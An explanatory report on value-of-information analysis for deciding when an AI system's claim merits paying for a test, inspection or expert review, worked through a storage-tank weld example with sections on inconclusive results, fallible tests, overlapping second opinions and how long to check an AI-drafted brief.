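# When to Pay for Physical or Expert Verification of an AI Claim: Value-of-Information Analysis

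## How to calculate what a check is worth

Value-of-information analysis is a method from decision theory for estimating the value of learning something before acting. A decision-maker estimates how well she expects to do with what she already knows, and how well she would expect to do if she learned more first. The difference is the most she should pay for the extra information. Statisticians developed the method for business decisions, such as whether to accept a delivery of parts that may contain defects. Health economists have since used it to judge whether another clinical trial would be worth its cost.

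In this report, a claim is a statement by an AI system that someone must act on or set aside, such as that a weld is sound, that a new material can exist, or that a program contains a security flaw. A cheap first check, such as a second look at the evidence, often settles the matter. When it doesn't, a laboratory test, a site visit or an expert's review may be available, and "verification" means a more expensive check of this kind. Without any verification the errors would remain, but verifying every claim would use up much of the time and money that the AI system was meant to save.

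### A weld on a storage tank

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a drone to photograph one of its storage tanks, and an AI system classifies an old weld as sound based on the photographs. The maintenance manager can act on that claim and leave the weld alone, disregard it and replace the weld, or pay an inspector to check the weld before she decides.

Four quantities describe her position. The probability of truth, *p*, is the chance that the weld is sound given everything she knows before she hires anyone: the system's record on similar welds, the age of the tank, and a colleague's opinion of the photographs. Here *p* is 0.95. The value if true, *V*, is what she gains by acting on a true claim instead of setting it aside. Here it is $20,000, the price of the needless replacement she avoids. The damage if false, *D*, is what she loses by acting on a false claim instead of setting it aside,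 which she estimates at $180,000. The cost of verification, *c*, covers everything the inspection uses up, say $3,000.

Both *V* and *D* are measured relative to replacing the weld, so replacement has a payoff of zero. If a leak would cost the company $200,000 in total, *D* is $180,000, because leaving the bad weld in place saves the $20,000 a new one would cost. Working in differences also saves effort. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the example of a firm deciding how much stock to order. Its total profit depends on purchasing and accounting costs that nobody can trace to a particular order, but those costs hardly vary with the quantity ordered, so the firm can leave them out when it compares quantities.

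*c* includes burdens that never appear on an invoice, such as delay, the use of an expert's scarce hours, and harm or annoyance to the people the check disturbs. Raiffa and Schlaifer require only that the costs of checking and the consequences of acting be measured in a common unit, which need not be money. A clinic director testing a new drug might count patients cured, both in the trial and among those whom the eventual choice of drug will affect. An administrative nuisance can be counted as the amount the manager would pay to be rid of it. But each unit must be worth roughly the same across the whole range of outcomes. For example, a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $180,000 cannot treat that loss as only nine times as important as a $20,000 saving.

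Suppose for a moment that no inspector is available. Leaving the weld alone gains $20,000 with probability 0.95 and loses $180,000 with probability 0.05, so the expected gain is $19,000 − $9,000 = $10,000. Replacing it gains nothing. The manager's default action, meaning what she would do if no further check were possible, is therefore to trust the claim. In general, trusting beats setting aside when

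*pV* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*V* + *D*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability, which for the weld is 180,000/200,000, or 0.9. A weld with an 85 per cent chance of being sound should still be removed, because leaving a bad weld in place costs nine times what leaving a sound one saves.

### What the truth is worth

If the inspector never errs, the manager can calculate what an inspection is worth before paying for it by considering the two possible reports. With probability 0.95, the inspector finds the weld sound. The manager then leaves it in place, as she would have done anyway, so the report gains her nothing. With probability 0.05, the inspector finds the weld unsound, and the manager replaces a weld she would otherwise have left in place, which saves her $180,000. The expected gain is 0.05 × $180,000 = $9,000.

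That figure is the value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning the truth before acting. When the default is to trust the claim, it equals (1 − *p*)*D*. When the default is to set the claim aside, learning the truth helps only if the claim is correct, because the manager then avoids a replacement, so the value is *pV*. With *p* at 0.8, the manager would replace the weld without a check, and learning the truth would be worth 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000.

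Raiffa and Schlaifer prove the general result behind both formulas, which is that the value of perfect information equals the expected loss from choosing now. The loss in each possible state of the world is the difference in payoff between the best act for that state and the act the decision-maker would choose now. The manager's expected loss from choosing now is therefore also $9,000, so she should never spend more than that on checking this weld, however good the check.

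The ceiling can rule out a check, but it is much less useful for showing that a check is worthwhile. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) make this point about medical research in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, which applies the method to a drug for Alzheimer's disease. If perfect information about the drug is worth less than a trial would cost, the trial is not worth running. If it is worth more, the trial might be worth running, but someone still has to estimate the value of what a real trial, with a limited number of patients, would contribute. Decision analysts call this smaller amount the value of sample information. It has to be estimated for any check that can err, but the weld example doesn't need a separate estimate because its inspector is infallible.

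The table gives the value of perfect information for the same weld at different values of *p*, and what remains after paying $3,000 for it.

| Probability that the weld is sound | Default action | Value of perfect information | Net gain from a $3,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Replace | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.50 | Replace | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 0.80 | Replace | $16,000 | $13,000 |
| 0.90 | Either | $18,000 | $15,000 |
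| 0.95 | Trust | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.98 | Trust | $3,600 | $600 |
| 0.995 | Trust | $900 | −$2,100 |

An inspection is worth most to the manager at 0.9, the break-even probability, because the choice between trusting the weld and replacing it is closest there. At even odds, she already has a good option, which is to replace the weld. If she followed the common instinct to send an expert the claims the AI system is least sure about, she would therefore send the wrong ones in this case.

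Below the peak at 0.9, each extra percentage point of probability adds $200 to the value of knowing the truth, and above it each point removes $1,800. It therefore hardly matters to the manager whether the system is right 50 or 54 per cent of the time, but going from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the value from $9,000 to $1,800, and the inspection is no longer worth its cost.

### The verification band

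A manager who hires the perfect inspector pays the fee *c* either way and gains *V* only if the weld is sound, so her expected payoff is *pV* − *c*. Two comparisons then determine when she should pay.

Verifying beats setting the claim aside when *pV* − *c* > 0, which means *p* > *c*/*V*. With a $3,000 fee, the threshold is 3,000/20,000, or 0.15. If the claim is less likely than that to be true, the fee exceeds the expected saving, and she should replace the weld without checking.

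Verifying is better than trusting when *pV* − *c* > *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. The *pV* terms cancel, so verifying is better when the expected damage from trusting, (1 − *p*)*D*, is greater than the fee, *c*. This is equivalent to *p* < 1 − *c*/*D*. Here, the check is worth its fee only when *p* is below 1 − 3,000/180,000, or about 0.983.

The verification band is the range between these limits, from 0.15 to 0.983 for the weld. A *p* of 0.95 falls inside the band, so the manager should hire the inspector, for an expected net gain of $6,000. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same two limits for a reader deciding whether to ignore, verify or trust a research paper, with the author's reputation in place of *p*.

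A higher fee narrows the band from both ends. At $9,000 it runs from 0.45 to 0.95, which puts the manager's weld exactly on the upper edge. The two limits meet when *c*/*V* = 1 − *c*/*D*, and solving for *c* gives

*c* = *VD*/(*V* + *D*),

or $18,000 for the weld. That is the peak value in the table, as it has to be: once the fee reaches the most that the truth could ever be worth, no value of *p* justifies paying it. From there on the manager trusts above 0.9 and replaces below it. Kuhle's interest is in what happens as the flood of papers makes each hour of a reader's attention dearer and pushes *c* towards this limit.

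### Why high stakes are not enough

High stakes alone don't justify a check, though people often defend checks that way. The value of a check also depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong. At *p* = 0.995, a bad weld would still cause $180,000 in damage, but knowing for certain whether the weld is bad is worth only 0.005 × $180,000 = $900, so a $3,000 inspection loses money on average.

Raising the stakes increases the value of a check only up to a limit. If *p* stays at 0.95 and the damage grows tenfold, to $1.8 million, trusting the claim has an expected payoff of $19,000 − $90,000, a loss of $71,000, so the default switches to replacing the weld. The value of perfect information becomes *pV*, or $19,000, roughly double what it was. If the damage then grows another thousandfold, that value is still $19,000. Replacing the weld removes the danger for $20,000, so no inspector's report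 can save the manager more than that. In general, the ceiling *VD*/(*V* + *D*) is always lower than the smaller of *V* and *D*. When a cheap and safe alternative exists, the risk of enormous damage is a reason to take it, and justifies paying for a check only up to the price of that alternative.

A check is worth something only if it might change the action. The inspection would be worth nothing if the company had already ordered a new tank and would scrap the old one before refilling it, if its insurer insisted on a new weld regardless, or if the laboratory would report only after the crew had refilled the tank. In each case the manager would do the same thing whatever the result, so the inspection would be worth nothing even if the weld were as likely bad as good and *D* were huge. Raiffa and Schlaifer illustrate this with a graph of three possible acts, where learning the state of the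 world adds exactly zero if the act already chosen is the best one for that state.

Before calculating anything, a manager can write down what she would do after a good report and what she would do after a bad one. If the two entries match, she can save the fee. An inspection might still calm her nerves or protect her from blame later, and she may be willing to pay for those benefits, but they are separate from the value of the information to her decision.

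Information also never has negative value in this framework before *c* is subtracted. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) sets out the theorem that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse in expectation, and very often does better, by taking free information before a decision. Any reason not to verify must therefore come from *c*, so it matters that *c* includes delay and harm as well as the fee.

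### Where the method came from

The central idea is older than the papers usually cited for it. Pettigrew traces the definition to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and adds that Frank Ramsey had reached the theorem in notes he never published. Economists mostly cite the statistician David Blackwell, who gave a more general version in 1951, while philosophers of science mostly cite I. J. Good, who wrote in 1967.

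Raiffa and Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, turned the idea into a procedure that a business could follow. They called its main step preposterior analysis. Before buying a sample, the decision-maker works out the best act for each result the sample might give, then averages the values of those acts, weighted by how likely each result is. The manager did this on a small scale when she went through the inspector's two possible reports.

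Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* gives the example of a construction company preparing a sealed bid for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. A clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. Without this information, the company picks the bid that best balances its chance of winning against its margin. If it knows the rival bid, it bids just under it whenever that would cover its expected costs, and otherwise stays out. The most the company should pay the clairvoyant is the average difference in profit between these two ways of bidding.

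Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used the same reasoning for a doctor who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and follow its result. They derived two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat without testing, and only between the two should she order the test. If the claim is "this patient has the disease" and acting on it means treating, these thresholds are the two ends of the verification band. The paper's formulas are more general than the ones for the weld because they allow for tests that err and tests that harm the patient.

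### When the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p* or *D*. The manager's 0.95 may have come from the vendor of the AI system, and her $180,000 from a rough memory of the last leak. Multiplying two guesses gives another guess, and expressing it in dollars may make it seem more reliable than it is.

Raiffa and Schlaifer answered this in 1961. They argued that a decision-maker who refuses to write down numbers still weighs chances against consequences, but does so by unaided intuition, and her decisions remain "essentially arbitrary". They accused statisticians of treating .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. They also conceded that formal analysis belongs only in those parts of a problem where the decision-maker expects it to be worthwhile, and that informal judgement may properly do the rest. Their argument is persuasive, but it shows only that some guess is unavoidable.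 The manager could still reasonably doubt that her guesses are good enough to act on.

A stronger reply is that she only needs to know which side of a threshold the numbers fall on, not their exact values. NIST, the American standards institute, defines break-even analysis as a technique for finding the minimum or maximum value a variable can have with a project's benefits still equal to its costs. For the weld, she would solve for the value at which her decision changes.

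With *p* at 0.95 and the fee at $3,000, the inspection is worth paying for only when 0.05 × *D* is more than $3,000, which means *D* is more than $60,000. If the manager is confident that a leak would do more damage than that, she should hire the inspector, and she doesn't have to decide whether the damage would be $120,000 or $180,000. She should still hire the inspector if *D* is above $380,000. Her default then changes from trusting to replacing, but knowing the truth is then worth $19,000, still far above the fee.

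Alternatively, we can hold *D* at $180,000. The upper end of the band, 0.983, corresponds to one bad weld in every sixty that the system passes. Hardly anyone can say whether *p* is 0.95 or 0.96, but maintenance records might well show whether more than one in sixty approved welds has turned out bad.

If she doubts both numbers, she can test the combination least favourable to an inspection. Suppose she puts *p* anywhere from 0.90 to 0.97 and *D* anywhere from $120,000 to $400,000. The case for inspecting is weakest at *p* = 0.97 and *D* = $120,000, where knowing the truth is worth $3,600. That still exceeds the fee, so the inspection is worth buying throughout the range and she can stop refining her estimates. If she doubts only *p* and faces a single decision, she can use its average, because her expected payoff from either act is linear in *p*. For example, if she thinks 0.90 and 0.99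 are equally likely, she can use 0.945.

Near the break-even point, a wrong decision costs little. At *p* = 0.98 the inspection gains the manager $600 on average, so wrongly skipping it costs her $600. Larger errors about *p* cost more, especially when she overestimates it. If she believes that *p* is 0.99 when it is really 0.90, she will skip an inspection with an expected net gain of $15,000. If she makes the opposite error, she will buy an inspection that loses $1,200 on average. With a perfect check at this price, then, a manager who suspects that the vendor's accuracy figures are too high has good reason to lean towards checking.

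The method can also show which estimates are most worth improving. Claxton and colleagues needed to know how long the Alzheimer's drug kept working, but the trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks. They surveyed 13 clinical experts and represented the answers as a spread of possible durations, with a mean of 78 weeks and a standard deviation of about 47. They regarded the money value of a year in full health as a choice for policymakers, so they ran the calculation at values from $1,000 to $100,000. They then estimated what better information about each input would be worth. *Cost-Volume-Profit Analysis and the Value of Information* applies similar reasoning to business forecasts: before accepting or rejecting a project, a firm should use the value of perfect information to help judge whether its data are adequate for the decision.

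Break-even reasoning fails when nobody can tell whether the chance of error is above or below the break-even point. Suppose an AI system reads a dam's sensors and declares it safe for the coming wet season. Lowering the reservoir as a precaution would cost $50 million, a collapse would cost $20 billion more than that precaution, and a full survey would cost $5 million. A perfect survey pays if the chance that the claim is false exceeds one in 4,000. One engineer puts that chance at one in 1,000, which makes the survey worth $20 million. Another puts it at one in 100,000, which makes the survey worth $200,000. Comparable dams have failed too rarely for the record to show who is right, and averaging the two estimates requires deciding how much weight each engineer deserves, which is what is in dispute. The calculation narrows the disagreement to one probability but cannot resolve it. The rule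 itself is also less widely accepted in such cases. Pettigrew points out that the standard results about the value of information change under theories of choice that give extra weight to risk, and for people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. Whoever is responsible for the dam will need some other basis for the decision, such as a rule fixed in advance about whose estimate prevails.

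Legal and professional duties also limit the method. Suppose the safety code for the tank requires a certified inspector's signature before anyone keeps an old weld in service. The manager then can't simply trust the AI system, however high *p* is, and can only compare inspecting with replacing. She should inspect whenever *p* exceeds 0.15, and even at 0.995 she has to pay the $3,000 if she wants to keep the weld. Treating the code as one more entry under *D* would be a mistake, because the calculation could then favour breaking it. Such rules are justified partly because a tank's neighbours bear losses that its owner's *D* may leave out, and because an owner who saves money by skipping inspections is badly placed to judge *p*.

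Some laws set requirements that vary with the circumstances. Claxton and colleagues discuss American legislation on the economic claims that companies make for their drugs. It borrows its standard of evidence from the Federal Trade Commission, so the amount of proof a company needs depends on the type of product, the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a truthful one and the cost of developing the proof. The last three resemble *D*, *V* and *c*. Nobody had proposed a method for estimating them when Claxton and colleagues wrote, so they offered value-of-information analysis.

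## Inconclusive results and imperfect tests

The weld example so far has had an inspector who never errs. Real checks are sometimes wrong, and many end without a verdict. Returning to the original estimate after an inconclusive first check is usually a mistake, because true and false claims seldom produce inconclusive results equally often.

Suppose the maintenance manager thinks the weld has a 0.95 chance of being sound, and she sends the drone back for close-up photographs. A colleague studies them and says he can't tell. Her records show that he gives this answer for 10 per cent of sound welds and 40 per cent of faulty ones, mostly because corrosion hides the surface and corroded welds are more often faulty.

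The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The manager started with odds of 19 to 1 that the weld was sound, so her odds are now 4.75 to 1, and *p* falls to 0.826.

That is below the break-even probability of 0.9, so her default action changes from leaving the weld alone to replacing it. After the colleague's "can't tell", the value of perfect information rises from $9,000 to *pV*, or 0.826 × $20,000, which is about $16,500, so the most she should pay to learn the truth nearly doubles.

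She doesn't need exact rates to reach this conclusion. Her default changes if faulty welds produce the answer more than about 2.1 times as often as sound ones, and her records may well be good enough to show that, even if they can't distinguish a rate of 35 per cent from one of 40 per cent.

If the trouble was a loose lens that blurs one photograph in five, whatever the state of the weld, the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 19 to 1, knowing the truth is still worth $9,000, and the next step is to tighten the lens and retake the photograph. An inconclusive result can also be evidence that the weld is sound. Suppose fresh paint hides the surface, and the company paints its best-maintained tanks most often, so that 40 per cent of sound welds and 10 per cent of faulty ones give no answer. The odds then rise to 76 to 1 and *p* to 0.987. This is just above the verification band for a perfect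 $3,000 inspection, so she should accept the weld as it is without paying for one.

Medical statisticians draw similar distinctions. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) separate uninterpretable results, such as a poor-quality scan, from intermediate results, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. They reserve "indeterminate" for an intermediate result whose likelihood ratio is exactly 1. They also advise asking why a test was inconclusive. If the reason is clearly unrelated to the patient's condition, the doctor can usually repeat the test. If it is related, the inconclusive result is itself evidence about the condition.

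### What happens when researchers drop the inconclusive results

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, measured how informative inconclusive results can be. They asked 228 American firearm examiners to compare fired cartridge cases under a microscope and say whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners made 1,811 comparisons, answering "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive" each time. They answered "inconclusive" for 6.5 per cent of the pairs from the same gun and 35.9 per cent of the pairs from different guns.

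The likelihood ratio of an inconclusive answer was therefore about 0.18, which makes it evidence in the suspect's favour. The ratio was 0.31 for a Beretta model, whose marks are harder to compare, and 0.018 for a HiPoint model. If the odds were even beforehand, an inconclusive answer raises the probability that the guns were different to 76 per cent for the Beretta and 98 per cent for the HiPoint.

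*How to make better forensic decisions* describes an examiner who judges similarity on a scale with two cut-offs and defaults to "inconclusive" for everything between them. If similarity were all that mattered, Guyll and colleagues would have expected a more even split. They suggest the results are lopsided because examiners hold the two definite verdicts to different standards. Close agreement between marks can justify an identification, but debris, wear or different ammunition might make one gun leave dissimilar marks, so some examiners avoid eliminations, and some laboratories forbid them on this evidence alone. In the experiment, some examiners frequently answered "inconclusive" for different guns while others rarely or never did. For an examiner who never eliminates, "inconclusive" may be the closest available answer to "these don't match", so the same answer should move a reader's odds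 by different amounts depending on who gives it.

Some examiners also recorded which way their inconclusive results leaned. For the Beretta, they reported some agreement, but too little for an identification, in 36 of 454 same-gun pairs and 11 of 451 different-gun pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favour of a match. They reported some disagreement, but too little for an elimination, in 1 same-gun pair and 92 different-gun pairs, a ratio of about 0.01. Both answers count as "inconclusive", although they point in opposite directions. A decision-maker should therefore ask the first checker which way he was leaning before paying for anything else.

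Dropping inconclusive results makes a test look better than it is. The examiners in this study correctly eliminated 99.1 per cent of the different-gun pairs on which they reached a verdict, but only 63.5 per cent of all different-gun pairs, because more than a third never received a verdict. The first figure would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to pay for the test.

In medicine, too, leaving out inconclusive results can make a test look more informative than it is. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, pooled studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, including some scans that doctors could not read. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan was 9.1 without the unreadable scans and 4.4 with them. For a patient who starts at even odds, a positive scan means a 90 per cent chance of disease by the first figure and 81 per cent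 by the second. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that 40 per cent of studies of these scans left out missing or inconclusive results. They also cite a finding that only a third of the diagnostic studies in a set of systematic reviews adequately reported inconclusive results and how they were handled.

The "intention to diagnose" approach instead counts every inconclusive result as a mistake. An unreadable scan of a sick patient becomes a false negative, and one of a healthy patient becomes a false positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this approach as a conservative choice that avoids overstating accuracy, but Stahlmann and colleagues report evidence that it also gives substantially biased estimates.

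A decision-maker can give the inconclusive result its own likelihood ratio instead of choosing between these approaches. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing a full table of how often a method answers "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive" for true matches and for non-matches. They imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that is always right. The first is useless, but both have error rates of zero because neither ever makes a false identification or a false exclusion.

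The manager's own records may also be misleading. If her company has only tested welds that looked suspicious, she can learn little from the results about how often welds that look sound are bad. Stahlmann and colleagues describe the medical version of this problem, in which patients with a positive first test are more likely to receive the definitive one. Leaving out the unverified patients makes the first test seem better at detecting disease, and worse at clearing healthy people, than it is. An occasional definitive check on a randomly chosen weld would help correct this.

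### What a fallible test is worth

The manager's estimate is now *p* = 0.826, and she intends to replace the weld. Suppose the $3,000 inspection is an ultrasonic test that passes 95 per cent of sound welds and 10 per cent of faulty ones. To value the test, she works out what she would do after each result.

If the weld passes, the odds that it is sound rise from 4.75 to 1 to about 45 to 1, because a sound weld is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. This raises *p* to 0.978, above 0.9, so she leaves the weld in place. If the weld fails, *p* drops to 0.209 and she replaces it, as she would have done without the test, so the test can benefit her only if the weld passes.

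The probability that the weld is sound and passes is 0.826 × 0.95 = 0.785, in which case she saves $20,000. The probability that it is faulty and passes is 0.174 × 0.10 = 0.0174, in which case she loses $180,000. The expected gain, called the value of sample information, is about $15,700 − $3,100, or roughly $12,600. After the $3,000 fee, she is about $9,600 better off.

Write *s* for the share of true claims that a test passes and *f* for the share of false claims that it passes. When the default is to set the claim aside, the test is worth

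*psV* − (1 − *p*)*fD*,

and when the default is to trust the claim, it is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*D* − *p*(1 − *s*)*V*.

If the relevant expression is negative, the test is worth zero, because the manager can ignore the result. With a perfect test, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the formulas reduce to the earlier ones for perfect information.

The test is worth about $4,000 less than perfect information. Needlessly replacing sound welds that fail the test accounts for about $800 of the gap, and faulty welds that pass account for the other $3,100. If a supplier offered to halve one of the two error rates, the manager should choose the rate at which faulty welds pass, even though sound welds that fail are more than twice as common (about 4.1 per cent of welds like this one, compared with 1.7 per cent for faulty welds that pass).

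Errors also narrow the verification band. At $3,000, the ultrasonic test is worth buying only when *p* is between about 0.57 and 0.975, compared with 0.15 to 0.983 for a perfect inspection. When *p* is low, a pass isn't convincing enough to justify keeping the weld.

### Why a weak check can be worth nothing

Instead of ordering the ultrasonic test, the manager could ask another colleague to look at the photographs. Suppose this colleague approves 60 per cent of sound welds and 40 per cent of faulty ones, which is better than chance. If he approves the weld, *p* rises from 0.826 to 0.877, and if he doesn't, it falls to 0.76. Both figures are below 0.9, so she replaces the weld either way and his opinion is worth nothing to her.

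Two favourable opinions from colleagues who err independently would raise *p* to 0.914, enough to change her mind. The table compares the value of larger batches of independent opinions with that of the ultrasonic test, assuming each opinion costs $400 of a colleague's time.

| Check | Result needed to keep the weld | Value of the check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 opinion | None is enough | $0 | $400 |
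| 2 opinions | 2 favourable | $940 | $800 |
| 3 opinions | 3 favourable | $1,570 | $1,200 |
| 5 opinions | At least 4 favourable | $2,840 | $2,000 |
| 10 opinions | At least 6 favourable | $5,260 | $4,000 |
| Ultrasonic test | A pass | $12,570 | $3,000 |

Ten opinions cost more than the ultrasonic test and are worth less than half as much. A manager who keeps ordering the cheapest available check until the matter is settled can easily spend more than a good test would have cost.

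In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If information is worth anything, its value must then start flat and rise later, so for a while each extra unit is worth more than the one before. With most goods, each extra unit is worth less. Chade and Schlee (2001) point out in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that, as a result, buyers won't demand small quantities of information, and their demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls.

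One of the conditions is that the best action must not change abruptly when beliefs change slightly. This condition fails when the decision-maker is exactly indifferent between two actions. If the manager's *p* were 0.9, the break-even point, the colleague's weak opinion would be worth $3,600, because even a small change in *p* would make one action better than the other. At 0.826, the same opinion is worth nothing. The first section showed that perfect information is worth most near the break-even point. The effect is more extreme for weak checks, which may have no value away from that point.

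Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, accepts this reasoning but points out that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. He measures it by how far a check is expected to move beliefs and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful check of each size, so even a tiny amount of information has positive value. If she instead gets the least useful check of each size, the value almost always starts at zero.

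Suppose the company's archive holds a recent laboratory certificate for one sound weld in twenty and for no faulty ones. A search will probably find nothing, but a certificate would prove that the weld is sound and save the cost of replacing it. The search is worth about $830 and the colleague's opinion is worth nothing, even though the search provides about 30 per cent less information on average, as measured by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It's therefore a mistake to dismiss a check merely because it usually turns up little. The manager should ask whether any result could raise her probability that the weld is sound above 0.9.

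### When to stop checking

For $14,000, a crew can also empty the tank, strip the coating and examine the weld directly, which never gives a wrong answer. If this were the only check, the manager should buy it at *p* = 0.826, because knowing the truth is worth $16,500 to her. But her expected gain after paying would be only $2,500, compared with $9,600 from the ultrasonic test, so she should order the ultrasonic test first.

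Once she has its result, the strip-down is no longer worth buying. After a pass, the chance of a faulty weld is about 0.022, so perfect information is worth 0.022 × $180,000, or about $3,900. After a fail, *p* is 0.209 and perfect information is worth 0.209 × $20,000, or about $4,200. Both are far below $14,000, so she should keep a weld that passes and replace one that fails. About one in 46 welds that pass will still be faulty, and she should accept that risk because removing it would cost more than it is worth.

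The two remaining values, weighted by how often each result occurs, average about $4,000, which is the original $16,500 minus the $12,600 that the ultrasonic test was worth. On average, each check reduces the remaining value of knowing the truth by exactly the value of that check. But a particular result can raise the remaining value, as the first colleague's "can't tell" did, and the manager should then be willing to spend more than she had planned.

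The general rule is to stop when every remaining plan for checking would cost more, on average, than it would gain, regardless of what she has already spent. If the value of perfect information is lower than the price of the cheapest remaining check, no plan can be worth its cost, and she can stop without further calculation.

The rule refers to plans because judging each check separately can make her stop too early. One colleague's opinion is worth nothing at 0.826, so she would never ask for it if she looked only at the next step. But suppose the photographs are all she has. She could ask one colleague, and a second only if the first approves the weld. This plan is worth $939 and costs $626 on average, since she often won't need the second opinion.

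*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same effect with a game in which players guess whether a jar is red or blue. Of the jar's 100 balls, 60 match its colour. A player who has drawn three red balls and one blue, replacing each ball, must buy at least three more draws to gain anything, because two blue balls would only produce a tie. A player who has drawn two red balls, and knows that two free draws are coming, can gain from buying a single draw, because three blue balls would outnumber the reds. A weak check may therefore be worth buying when the decision-maker knows that other evidence will follow.

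### Second opinions that repeat the first

The values in the table assume that the colleagues make their mistakes independently, but they are all looking at the same photographs. If one misleading shadow fools all of them, ten favourable opinions contain no more information than one, and the batch is worth nothing instead of $5,260.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both raise a flag, and their errors are independent, it is 83.1 per cent. Two flags together might therefore justify treatment when one would not. But if the AI system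 reproduced the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the second flag would leave the probability at 6.5 per cent.

Their model treats the evidence about a case as a large pool of separate cues. The person and the AI system each form an estimate by averaging some of these cues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already had. When the two estimates are equally precise, the paper's formula implies that the AI system adds (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times the precision that an independent estimate would add. That is one third when half of the AI system's cues are shared, and one ninth when 80 per cent are.

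A better model does not necessarily solve this. Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays about the same if an AI system improves by picking up more cues at random from the same pool. A newer image classifier may make the drone's first check more accurate, but it is still a poor second opinion on the old classifier's claims. The overlap can fall when the system gains a new source of evidence, such as another kind of sensor. An ultrasonic test has this advantage over another look at the photographs because it doesn't depend on what the camera could see.

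Someone who mistakes shared evidence for independent confirmation can be worse off than if she had never asked for a second opinion. In the model, this never happens when the overlap between her evidence and the AI system's is below one half. Above one half, a weak system makes her decisions worse, because she counts the shared evidence twice and gains too little new evidence to make up for it. If her estimate, the system's estimate and what was known beforehand are all equally precise, her decisions get worse when she already had more than three quarters of the system's cues.

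Double counting can also lead the manager to skip a test that is worth its fee. Suppose that after the first "can't tell", she runs a second AI model on the close-up photographs, and it also returns "inconclusive", because the same corrosion hides the weld from both. If the model always repeats the colleague's answer, its result adds no information and *p* should stay at 0.826. If she treats the answers as independent, she multiplies the odds by 0.25 again and gets a *p* of 0.54. At that probability, the ultrasonic test seems to be worth about $2,100, less than its $3,000 fee, so she replaces the weld without testing it and gives up an expected net gain of $9,600.

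This is an idealised model, and Amin and colleagues leave the measurement of overlap in real settings to future work. A company can still use its own records to estimate how often two checkers make the same errors. It can collect the welds that the first model misjudged, run the second model on them, and count how many it also misjudges. If the second model repeats 45 of 50 errors, its agreement with the first is worth little, however accurate it is overall.

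Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, offer a more general measure. They calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do using both a person's decisions and an AI system's predictions as evidence than using the person's decisions alone. They applied this to chest X-rays, deepfake videos and predictions of reoffending, and found that some models added more to human judgement than others of similar accuracy. A company choosing a second checker should therefore compare candidates by how much they add to the first one. A less accurate checker that makes different mistakes may be the better purchase.

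## How long an expert should check an AI-drafted report

The inspections and tests so far each had a fixed price. An expert reading a report can stop after two minutes or after forty, so she also has to decide how long to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint from October 2026, independent researcher Solomon Lijo offers a way to work this out.

His example is a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes an analyst 90 minutes to write by hand. Two analysts each receive an AI-drafted version. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks the draft looks good and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst seems to have saved 28 minutes more, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and someone will have to deal with them later.

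### When to stop reading

Lijo's calculation uses four quantities. The error probability, *q*, is the chance that the draft contains an error that matters, so it equals 1 − *p* for the claim that the draft is right. If there is an error, the analyst needs *k* minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to repair it. If she misses it, it takes up *C* minutes later, often of someone else's time. *C* corresponds to *D* in the weld example.

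This model of checking comes from the search theory Bernard Koopman wrote for the US Navy in 1946. If an expert looks steadily, with no idea where the error is, her chance of still having missed it after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*k*), where *k* is the average number of minutes needed to find it. If *k* is 5, she would find the error within five minutes 63 per cent of the time, and within ten minutes 86 per cent of the time.

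After *t* minutes, then, the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found is *q* × e^(−*t*/*k*). The next minute has roughly a 1/*k* chance of exposing such an error, and exposing it saves *C* − *R* minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute on average, so she should read until the chance of an unfound error has fallen to

*q*∗ = *k*/(*C* − *R*).

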